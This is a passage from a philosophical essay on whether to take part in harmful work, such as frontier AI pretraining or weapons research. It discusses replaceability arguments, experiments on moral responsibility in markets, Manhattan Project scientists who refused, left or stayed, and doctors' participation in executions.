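These effects do not always settle the matter. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work, and concedes that taking the weapons job might then be better on balance. George's situation is close to this. Williams had also considered such effects, and thought they would not change the utilitarian's answer in George's case, partly because George is not prominent enough for others to follow his example.

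One refusal can also lead to others. Glover calls this a spiral, and his main example is a small political party whose votes in one election lead more people to vote for it in the next. If one researcher's refusal made it easier for the next researcher to refuse, the first few refusals would do more than withhold those researchers' work. But nobody can predict whether or where a spiral will start.

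Asking "what if everyone did that?" is of limited help here. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but the philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair description of an act must include whatever affects its consequences. On his view, we should ask what would happen if every scientist accepted such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is much the same as for one scientist alone.

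### Small shares of a large harm

A researcher might instead argue that her contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, some of the bandits have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all their beans, but no bandit has taken enough from any one person for that person to notice.

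The bandits have done as much harm as they did the week before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could perceive that fraction. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It does not apply to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where a vote has no direct effect on who wins unless it decides the result. AI development may involve both kinds of case. A thousand small improvements might each make a model slightly more capable, while a particular dangerous ability might appear only once the model passes some threshold.

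Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a harsher version of the bandit story. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they leave every victim in agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he withdrew part of this. He had accused others of making a mistake by ignoring the effects of what people do together, and he now thought “the mistake was mine”. He argued that someone who judges acts by their consequences never needs to appeal to those joint effects.

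The bean and torturer cases don't rebut the older chemist's point that someone else will take the job. If one bandit stays home, each villager keeps an extra bean, but not if another bandit takes his place. Parfit has a case that fits replacement better, in which four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A rescuer could be one of the four, or she could save ten other people by herself while a fifth person takes her place on the platform. Her share of the miners would be 25 lives, yet she should obviously save the ten, because the miners will live either way. So it is a mistake to credit people with a share of a joint result when someone else would have filled in for them, at least when the question is how much good they do.

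### How much work a refusal prevents

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week working for a charity, and the next applicant would save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves one extra life a week. He argues that harmful jobs work similarly. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary, she adds only the emissions that her replacement would not have caused, which may be none.

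For Ines and the pretraining job, let p be the chance that the company would fill the post without her, and let r be the amount of work her replacement would do as a fraction of hers. If harm is proportional to work, the share of the harm that she adds by accepting is

1 − p × r.

Suppose Ines would do 100 units of work a year and the next candidate would do 80. If the company is certain to hire that candidate when she declines, she adds 20 units by accepting. If there is a 10% chance that the post stays empty, the expected work without her is 72 units, and she adds 28.

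This calculation is incomplete because it ignores what the next candidate would otherwise be doing. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement because in practice there is a chain of replacements. Suppose the next candidate already works in pretraining at a rival company, doing 80 units, and the rival would replace her with a newcomer to AI who would do 60. The total has to include both companies.

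| What happens if Ines declines | Total work if she accepts | Expected total if she declines | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires the next candidate | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| There is a 10% chance that the post stays empty | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| The same, but the next candidate leaves a rival, which hires a newcomer | 180 | 134 | 46 |

Under these made-up figures, once replacement is counted, Ines adds between a fifth and just under half of the harm she first seemed to add. If the next candidate came from a safety team, declining could do harm by drawing that person into pretraining. In George's case, if his rival would do one and a half times as much weapons research, then p is 1, r is 1.5, and George adds minus 50% of the harm he first seemed to add.

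The figures are hard to find. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours gave replaceability less weight than it had before and suggested asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire the applicant. It also noted that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. A strong researcher who is sure that anyone could do her work is therefore probably wrong. In its later general advice on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours says that taking a job with seriously harmful direct effects is nearly always a mistake, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

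Ines must also apply the discount to the good she does. In the earlier example, the company's safety job would add 1 unit of expected harm and avert 5. If the company would certainly hire the next candidate, and she would do 80% as much of both, Ines would add only 0.2 units of harm and avert only 1 more unit, so the ratio would still be five to one. Discounting both sides equally can't make an impermissible job permissible, however much more weight harm done should carry than harm averted. The result changes if Ines differs from the next candidate in only one respect. Suppose the next candidate would advance the company's capabilities just as much but do half as much for safety. Then Ines would add no harm by accepting, and would avert 2.5 units.

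### Taking part when it makes no difference

Someone who sees the negative duty as a duty not to take part will say this arithmetic is irrelevant. The duty is about what Ines does, and if she joins the pretraining team, she does all 100 units of her work, even if someone else would have done it otherwise. Glover thinks consequences should decide, but he points out that the excuse "someone else will do it" would also cover hired killers and police torturers, since someone can always be found for those jobs. Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person affects whether he dies, but hardly anyone would say that neither did wrong.

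Foot's account explains this easily. The man has a right not to be shot by either gunman, and he does not lose it because a second one is present. Similarly, if a second jeep close behind the rescuers were certain to run over the man on the road, the first driver would still need a justification for running him over herself.

But Oskar Schindler's case is hard to explain if we ignore replacement entirely. MacAskill cites him because he ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Few people think he should have refused to run them. Jim's case is similar. If he accepts, he will kill one prisoner, but all twenty would die otherwise, and they want him to accept. MacAskill argues that the people whom climate change harms most would, if they understood the situation, likewise ask Sophie to take the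 petrochemical job, because they might benefit from her donations and her engineering would leave them no worse off.

This reasoning works only if the job makes nobody worse off. A financial trader who replaces another trader changes who gets hurt. Even if she hurts fewer people, the new victims have a complaint against her. MacAskill therefore requires a larger benefit in such cases when the total harm does not fall. An AI catastrophe would probably have nearly the same victims whoever built the model, so Ines's position resembles Jim's more than the trader's does. One difference is that Jim's prisoners have told him what they want.

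MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, and he excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as killing for hire. He replies only that many people lack commitments like George's and that others misunderstand their own. A campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company, for example, may be overlooking the best way to limit climate change. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the work would have. This is persuasive about Engels, whose work at the firm supported his cause, but less so about someone whose daily work is the thing she opposes.

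The discount is therefore best applied to only one of Ines's reasons for declining. Replacement reduces the harm she would add, but not her part in the work, so it doesn't weaken any reason she has not to take part. That reason may not be very strong, but it could still decide the matter. If the company could replace her perfectly, accepting the pretraining job would do no extra harm, but it would do no extra good either, apart from what she did with her salary. “It's happening anyway”, the excuse that Coxon rejected when he left Anthropic, is not by itself a reason to join in. George has other reasons to accept, because his family is in need and his rival would do more harm.

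### Experiments on the replacement excuse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how strongly this excuse affects behaviour by offering people money to let a mouse die. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes the design. Each subject decided whether one mouse lived and watched a video of a mouse being killed humanely. Some chose alone between the mouse's life and 10 euros. Others bargained with one buyer or traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, where a deal meant that a mouse died. Of those who chose alone, 45.9% gave up the mouse for 10 euros, compared with 75.9% in the larger market. Falk suggested in a university press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that traders could tell themselves that someone else would buy or sell if they did not.

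The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that excuse, because the traders also bargained, watched each other and decided repeatedly. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found that the gap between individuals and markets disappeared when people in both settings made repeated decisions.

Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech came closer by varying whether a person's choice decided the outcome. They put subjects in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. More people took it than when each decided alone about a single mouse. A member who expected someone else to take the money could think that her refusal would save no mice, and the researchers found that this belief explained much of the increase. In related work by Falk and Szech, almost a third of subjects paid to make their own part in a morally questionable outcome less decisive.

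In *Morals in multi-unit markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) varied how easily other traders could replace someone who refused to trade. Five buyers and five sellers traded for money, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In the first version, each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal could reduce the total number of trades. In the second, each could trade three units, but the market was also larger, so a refusal could still reduce the total. In the third, any single trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could always make a trade that one person declined. When trades brought only a tiny profit and cancelled a much more valuable donation, 16% of people tried to make them in the first version, 32% in the second and 83% in the third.

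The least scrupulous traders might have produced this result by making most of the deals. To check, Ziegler and colleagues ran the third version with groups of people who had all shown roughly average concern for the donations, and told them so. These groups behaved no better. In further sessions, people traded more when they believed others would replace them.

Outside markets, Bartling and Özdemir found that people made a selfish choice more often when someone else could make it instead, but only if no social norm condemned that choice. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study fit this pattern poorly. They judged the trades about equally inappropriate in all three versions, but in the third they made them anyway. Perhaps a norm is harder to follow when other people are visibly profiting from breaking it.

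The experiments cannot show that the excuse is bad. In the third market, a person who refused to trade probably did lose money without saving a vaccine. But after trading, people in the larger markets also underestimated how much the others had cared about the donations when deciding alone. If Ines judged her colleagues' scruples by how quickly frontier companies fill vacancies, she could make the same error and overestimate the chance that the next candidate would accept.

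## The Manhattan Project: scientists who refused, left or stayed

Real physicists faced a choice similar to that of Williams's George during the Second World War, when the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. Lise Meitner declined to join it. Joseph Rotblat joined and then left. James Franck and Leo Szilard stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb.

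### Meitner's refusal

Meitner's research had helped make the bomb conceivable. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin, where Meitner had worked with Hahn until she fled the Nazis that year. She and her nephew Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. When the Allies invited her to work on the bomb, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, while Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner*, which cites Ruth Sime's biography, dates the reply to 1943.

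The project finished its bombs without Lise Meitner, so her refusal probably changed little except her own part in them. She did not condemn everything that came of the work. On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, she told Eleanor Roosevelt on American radio that she hoped the bomb would help to end the war and that people could use the new source of energy for peaceful work. This was consistent with her refusal, which concerned her own work. A person can decline to build a weapon and still hope that some good comes of it once it exists, though Glover might say that she kept her hands clean while hoping to benefit from what others had done.

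### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat was still in Poland in February 1939 when the idea of an atomic bomb occurred to him. His experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei in a very fast chain reaction. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland that September, he decided to work on the bomb so that nobody would use it. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation with another could stop him from using it, and he says this argument quieted his conscience.

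Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool and reached Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He enjoyed working with so many great scientists but was "very unhappy" throughout his stay, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a profile from the US Department of Energy. He saw how much effort the bomb demanded even from a country whose industry the war had left intact, and concluded that Germany was unlikely to build one in time, but he stayed because he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut.

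Rotblat explained why he left in his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that he was betraying an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home. In *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

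The laboratory's intelligence chief responded by accusing Rotblat, in a thick dossier, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

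Rotblat's silence removed much of the wider influence that Glover hoped a principled refusal might have, because colleagues who thought he had left for family reasons had no example to follow. Rotblat first published his reasons forty years later. The project had lost one physicist, and it tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and he tried to explain why they didn't leave when he did. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to oppose its use after the war. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups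 were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

These are Rotblat's own impressions, and they may favor the choice he made. Still, scientists who stayed for either of the first two reasons put off the decision until the bomb existed, when they could no longer refuse to build it. Rotblat adds in his interview with the National Security Archive that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners of war led many people who had wanted the bomb as a deterrent to think that the Allies might have to drop it. He did not claim to be immune to such pressures. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

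### The scientists who stayed and objected

Franck and Szilard worked at the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945, after the government's advisers had recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, Franck chaired a committee of seven that argued against this. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they felt a duty to speak because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. Scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries. The committee thought nuclear physicists no longer could, partly because science could offer no defence against this weapon.

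The committee's case was mostly strategic. Scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. After that, its crowded cities would make it an easy target. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement looked hopeless, the committee thought it better to delay even a demonstration, since an arms race would begin the next morning. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and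 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives that dropping the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. A panel of leading physicists, including Compton, saw “no acceptable alternative to direct military use”. The panel did not believe that any technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists who stayed to prevent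 harm therefore disagreed about how to do so.

Szilard then organised a petition. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard had defended an earlier draft in a letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that it mattered that many scientists should go on record, however small the chance of changing the outcome. He added that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest would have endangered those Germans' lives, while the scientists themselves risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

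Szilard may have underestimated that risk. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, found lists in the same archive file that labeled the signers "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date each had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Franck and Szilard could make an informed case only because they had worked on the bomb, while Rotblat, who had left, could not even say why he had done so. Staying helped them make their case, but it did not give them influence over the decision. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck report, remembered feeling surrounded by “a kind of soundproof wall”. They also had little left to bargain with, because the army had tested its first bomb the day before the date on Szilard's petition. By then even a mass resignation could not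 have kept the weapon from the government.

Their efforts had more effect after the war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded in September 1945 to address the consequences of the scientists' work, essentially grew out of the Franck committee, and Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973. In October 1945, he and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

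### What Rotblat did next

After refusing, Rotblat also took up a positive duty. The bomb had convinced him that even pure research is soon put to use, and he wanted to decide how his own would be used. He chose medicine and spent the rest of his academic career in a medical college and hospital. This satisfied him personally, but he grew more worried about the hydrogen bomb, which he knew about from Los Alamos. He helped set up the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. Through this work he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Their collaboration led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries, including both sides of the Cold War, discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the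 role of nuclear arms in international affairs.

Nobody can say how much danger those efforts removed, but they show that someone can refuse to do harmful work and still try to prevent the harm. Leaving the field would help make AI safer only if Ines did something else about the danger, as Rotblat did in several ways. He also had the latitude that an imperfect duty allows, since he could divide his time between medicine and campaigning as he saw fit.

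Some of his usefulness came from having taken part. He knew early about the hydrogen bomb because he had been at Los Alamos, and he could speak with authority as a former insider. This does not mean he should have joined for the sake of the campaign he might run later. But someone who has already done dangerous work may be able to help in ways that people who always refused cannot.

### Forge's rules and ideals

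The philosopher John Forge ranks the two duties explicitly. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), he follows Bernard Gert, who divides common morality into rules and ideals. Moral rules forbid people to cause harm unless they can justify it. Moral ideals encourage people to prevent harm, but nobody has to justify failing to follow them. Forge applies both to research, writing that scientists are “required not to do wrong by causing harm” and “encouraged to do good by preventing it” (quoted in Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of his book *The Responsible Scientist*).

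Gert and Forge hold that people are not required to prevent harm unless they have a special role, such as a lifeguard's. Under their ranking of duties, Rotblat had to justify joining the project, but Meitner did not have to justify staying out. Foot, by contrast, accepts some strict duties to prevent harm.

Forge's main argument for the ranking is that morality should be impartial. A person can avoid harming anyone, but she can give only limited help and must favour some people over others. He also thinks that everyone can follow a code against harming, and that everyone can agree to it because no rational person wants to be harmed.

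The argument from impartiality seems too quick. A doctor in a crowded emergency ward can't treat every patient, but she still has to treat some, and she can choose impartially by treating the most urgent first. A duty to help must be selective when help is limited, but that doesn't make it optional. Refraining from harm may also be harder than Forge suggests when a physicist's results can reach any government.

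### Providing the means

Forge accepts that providing the means to harm, as a physicist does by designing a bomb, is different from harming, and that extending the rule against harming to cover it takes further argument. He argues that a weapon's purpose is to harm and that its designer bears some responsibility for what people do with it. He therefore holds that weapons researchers need the same kind of justification as anyone who harms someone.

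Forge holds that scientists are also responsible for uses they foresee but do not intend. His example is research on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, which can dispose of hazardous waste but also yield material for bombs. A researcher who cares only about the waste must justify the project as if bombs were its main purpose. She may cite the good use in its favour only if that use prevents harm, not if it is merely convenient or profitable.

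Seumas Miller defends a related principle in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. He holds that people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm, even if they provide those means unintentionally. The principle applies when the means could do great harm and the recipients would do it if given the chance. Like Forge's rule, it has exceptions. Miller thinks, for example, that supplying guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others is presumably permissible.

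Miller's condition about what the recipients would do helps to explain why Rotblat changed his mind. Between 1939 and 1944 he learned nothing to suggest that the bomb would be more destructive than he had thought, but his view of what its owners would do with it changed. He had expected them to use it to deter Hitler, and then Groves told him that they had the Soviets in mind. But the principle does not settle the case by itself, because Miller is concerned with malevolent recipients, and someone who thinks that the attack on Hiroshima was justified will compare the American government to the police. Miller acknowledges that applying the principle is often a matter of judgment.

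In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) rejects the excuse, made by many scientists, that they are responsible only for their discoveries and that engineers and politicians must answer for how society uses those discoveries. He imagines a scientist who realises how to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb, a discovery useful only in offensive weapons. He asks whether she has a duty not to pursue it, even though others will probably find it within about five years.

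Heather Douglas had argued against the same excuse in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). People are responsible for some results they did not intend. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. Douglas sees no reason to exempt scientists merely because they are seeking knowledge. Scientists could let someone else weigh such risks, but they would then have to accept outside control over their research.

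Douglas's standard covers foreseeable misuse, but unlike Forge's it does not rank preventing harm below not causing it. Under her standard, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the good the research may do. Her standard also raises a question about Rotblat's decision to join. He thought carefully in 1939 about what Hitler would do with a bomb, but he might also have asked what the Allies would do with theirs if Germany never built one.

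Such questions are hard to answer from inside a secret project. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir criticise Forge for judging scientists as isolated individuals and neglecting the institutions around them, which compete for resources and conceal information. Rotblat's experience at Los Alamos supports their criticism. Germany had given up on the bomb long before he found out, so he kept working for months after his reason had disappeared.

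### When an enemy is building the same weapon

Rotblat's original argument is a serious challenge to Forge's ranking. If Germany was building a bomb, helping the Allies to build one first might have been the best way to prevent an enormous harm. Forge recognises that people usually defend weapons research as self-defence. He replies that even in direct self-defence, the harm inflicted must be proportionate to the harm prevented, and that someone who only makes the weapon will find this harder to judge. She would have to know whether the weapon was necessary, whether others would acquire it and use it for evil ends, and what the alternatives were. Forge thinks the answers almost never support weapons research. He allows for exceptional circumstances, but adds in a footnote that they never in fact arise.

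He also applies this to the Manhattan Project, and thinks the world would be better off if nobody had set it up. In his view, only a war could have justified the expense of the first nuclear weapons programme, so without the project there might be no nuclear weapons today. Hindsight partly supports his view, since the Allied bomb never deterred a German one and the United States used it against a country that had no such weapon. But Rotblat could not have known this in 1939, and a decision made under uncertainty can be right even if the danger it was meant to avert turns out not to exist.

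The earlier formula for weighing harms can take account of that uncertainty. Let q be the chance that the enemy will get the weapon, d the chance that having one's own would stop him from using it, and L the harm he would otherwise do. Let H be the expected harm from building one's own weapon, including its use and any arms race that follows, and let k again be the extra weight on harm that one helps to cause. Building it is justified if

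q × d × L > k × H.

Suppose that in 1939 q is 0.4, d is 0.5, L is 100 units, H is 4 and k is 3. The left side is 20 and the right side is 12, so the project is justified. Groves's remark makes a conflict with the Soviets seem more likely and raises H to 6, which brings the right side to 18, only just below the left. When q falls to 0.05 because Germany is losing, the left side drops to 2.5 and the project is no longer justified. These figures are invented, and any one scientist would be responsible for only a small share of either side. But they show that Rotblat could have been right both to join and to leave without changing his principles.

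None of this refutes the ranking, since Gert allows people to break a moral rule when they have a good enough reason. A counterexample would be a case in which a scientist was required to help prevent the harm and so acted wrongly by refusing. Meitner's refusal is not such a case, because other physicists were available to do the work. But suppose Germany had been close to finishing a bomb and the Allies could not have built theirs without her. Under Gert's scheme she would still have owed nobody a justification for declining, which is hard to believe. Forge seems right that Rotblat needed a strong reason to help build a bomb, but wrong that preventing harm is never more than an ideal.

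An enemy can also argue that it must build a weapon because the other side might. A German physicist could have said that he had to work on a bomb because the Americans might be building one, which they were. When each side acts on this fear, both can end up with a weapon that neither wanted. The same danger arises when companies race to build AI before a less careful rival does.

The weapon also remains after the reason for building it has gone. Franck and colleagues wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. By then Germany had surrendered, and they were trying to persuade the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. A scientist who accepts the argument from self-defence therefore needs to decide beforehand what would make her stop, and have some way of finding out when it has happened. Rotblat knew what would make him stop,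 but he had to rely on information from the project to learn that it had happened.

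## Doctors at executions and psychologists at interrogations

Franck and Szilard argued from inside the bomb project about how the government should use the bomb, but they had no part in using it. Doctors and psychologists have had to decide whether to take part in executions and interrogations themselves. A doctor could spare the prisoner pain, and a psychologist could stop an interrogator who was going too far. The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980. The American Psychological Association approved of psychologists helping with national security interrogations in 2005 and banned it in 2015.

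In medical ethics, the two duties are called nonmaleficence, the duty not to inflict harm, and beneficence, the duty to prevent harm, remove it and do good. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made these terms standard in their 1979 textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They think nonmaleficence is usually the stricter duty. A surgeon may not kill a prisoner, for example, even if the prisoner's organs would save two patients. But they don't put nonmaleficence first in every case. A doctor should give an injection that leaves a small swelling if the drug will save the patient's life. In their view, each principle binds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand, and someone has to judge whether it does.

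A doctor who reasoned this way would consider each execution separately and might sometimes decide to attend. The medical associations did not want to leave that decision to individual doctors.

### What counts as taking part in an execution

The American Medical Association first issued its rule in 1980, two years before Texas carried out the first execution by lethal injection. The method soon replaced almost all others. American Medical News (2004) counted 191 executions in the United States since 2001, 189 of them by lethal injection.

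The American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment* now says that a physician “must not participate in a legally authorized execution”. An older version, which the American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Capital Punishment* (2017) adopted, said only that a physician “should not be a participant”. The rule leaves opinions on the death penalty itself to each doctor's conscience. It rests on the idea that doctors belong to a profession dedicated to preserving life when there is hope of doing so.

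Under this rule, a doctor takes part in an execution if she would directly cause the death, would help or supervise someone else who causes it, or does something that could automatically start the execution. The association then gives examples of what counts as taking part and what does not.

| Matter | Counts as taking part | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sedatives | Giving them as part of the execution procedure | Giving them at the prisoner's own request to relieve acute suffering beforehand |
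| The death itself | Monitoring vital signs, even remotely | Certifying the death after someone else has declared it |
| Attendance | Watching as a physician | Watching in a wholly nonprofessional capacity |
| Fitness to be executed | Determining whether the prisoner is competent | Testifying about his diagnoses and mental state |
| Mental illness | Treating a prisoner so that he becomes competent to be executed | Treating him because psychosis is causing him extreme suffering |

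For lethal injections, the list of forbidden acts also includes choosing the injection site, starting the intravenous line, preparing the drugs, testing the equipment and advising the staff.

This is far more definite than anything Ines could consult about frontier AI. It defines taking part so broadly that a doctor who only gives technical advice by telephone has done so. Some of the distinctions are fine. A doctor may provide a tranquilliser if the prisoner asks for it, but not as part of the execution procedure. Still, a doctor can usually tell whether she is taking part, and so can anyone who investigates her afterwards.

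### How far the rule has teeth

The American Medical Association can expel a member but does not license doctors. The American Board of Anesthesiology has more power because it certifies specialists. On 15 February 2010, the board made the association's rule part of its own professional standards. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) warns that the board may revoke the certificate of anyone who takes part in a lethal injection. KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* reports that an anesthesiologist without a certificate could not work in most hospitals.

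The board had not disciplined anyone when Corrections1, a news site for prison staff, covered the new policy, but several anesthesiologists said it had already had a chilling effect. One, who had advised state prison officials about drug doses, called the threat a big deal and expected to be deterred by it. The policy's critics all declined to be named. Many states keep the members of their execution teams secret, so it is hard to know how many others have stopped or continued taking part.

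State law also limits enforcement. About half of the 35 states that then carried out executions required a doctor to be present, according to KHN. One was North Carolina, where the medical board had threatened to discipline doctors who did more than attend. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not discipline them, because the legislature had given doctors a role in executions.

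Some ethicists think the anesthesiologists' penalty is too severe. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarises an article by two of them, who accept that a private association may censure or dismiss members who attend executions, but object to a certifying body taking away a doctor's certificate for it. A doctor can go on working after losing her membership of a society, but if she loses her certificate she may have to give up most of her career over an act that is legal and that her state may have asked of her.

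### The argument from pain

For decades, most states used three drugs. The first was meant to make the prisoner unconscious, the second paralysed him and the third stopped his heart. If the first drug failed, he could suffocate while awake, unable to move or cry out. Anesthesiologists work to prevent this every day.

Executions go wrong fairly often. In *Gruesome Spectacles* (2014), the political scientist Austin Sarat examined 8,776 American executions between 1890 and 2010 and judged that 276 of them, about 3%, were botched. Lethal injection had the worst record, with 75 botched out of 1,054, or about 7%. Sarat counted visible failures, but a paralysed prisoner can suffer without showing it. To look for hidden cases, Leonidas Koniaris and colleagues obtained toxicology reports on 49 executed prisoners for a 2005 article in *The Lancet*. They found that 43 had less anaesthetic in their blood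 than surgery requires, and 21 had so little that they might have been aware. Other doctors objected that prison staff had taken many of the samples hours after death, when the concentration could have changed, so these figures are much less certain than Sarat's.

In the original notice of its policy, the anesthesiologists' board said that its members “can assuredly provide effective anesthesia”, but that doing so in order to cause a patient's death violates the duty to do no harm. First Things' *Anesthesiologists Instructed Not to Participate in Executions But Silence on Euthanasia/Assisted Suicide* (2010) quotes this passage, which the board dropped from its 2014 commentary.

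In *Lethal Injection and Physicians* (2007), Lee Black and Robert Sade argue against doctors attending executions. An execution harms the person executed and brings him no compensating benefit, so they think no rationale can justify a doctor's part in it. They also reject the defence that the doctor was not practising medicine, because medical ethics binds doctors whenever they use medical knowledge and skill. They report that some doctors who have attended executions disagree, and regard preventing needless pain as part of a doctor's role.

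Black and Sade reach their conclusion too quickly. They compare the execution with no execution, and the prisoner is obviously worse off if he is executed. But the doctor is choosing between an execution with her and one without her. If the state will kill the man whatever she does, her presence does him no harm and may spare him several minutes of agony. His position is close to that of the prisoners who beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, and he might well ask her to come.

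A better reply is that doctors make executions easier to carry out. The American Medical Association's *AMA to Supreme Court* quotes the association's brief to the Court, which calls the medical appearance of executions a delusion that “cheapens life and makes its extinction easier”. This claim is partly causal, and one episode supports it. In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an anesthesiologist was there to make sure he was unconscious. Two agreed to attend, but they withdrew hours before the execution, once they understood that they might have to step in if he woke. The state called off the execution and executed nobody for the next ten years. Litigation over the drugs accounted for much of the delay, but the delay began because nobody else would take the job. The older chemist told George that the work would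 go on without him, which would have been false in this case.

The strength of this reply depends on how often refusals have such an effect. Suppose a state plans 100 executions, of which 7 would go wrong without doctors, as in Sarat's figures, and only 1 would with them. If every execution will go ahead regardless, the doctors' refusal leaves six prisoners to a worse death and saves nobody. If the refusal stops two executions, two prisoners live and about six others still die a worse death. Most people would probably prefer this to having doctors attend and all 100 prisoners die, though the six who suffer might not. Nobody knows how many executions refusals stop, and the number must differ greatly between a state whose law requires a doctor and one that can use prison technicians.

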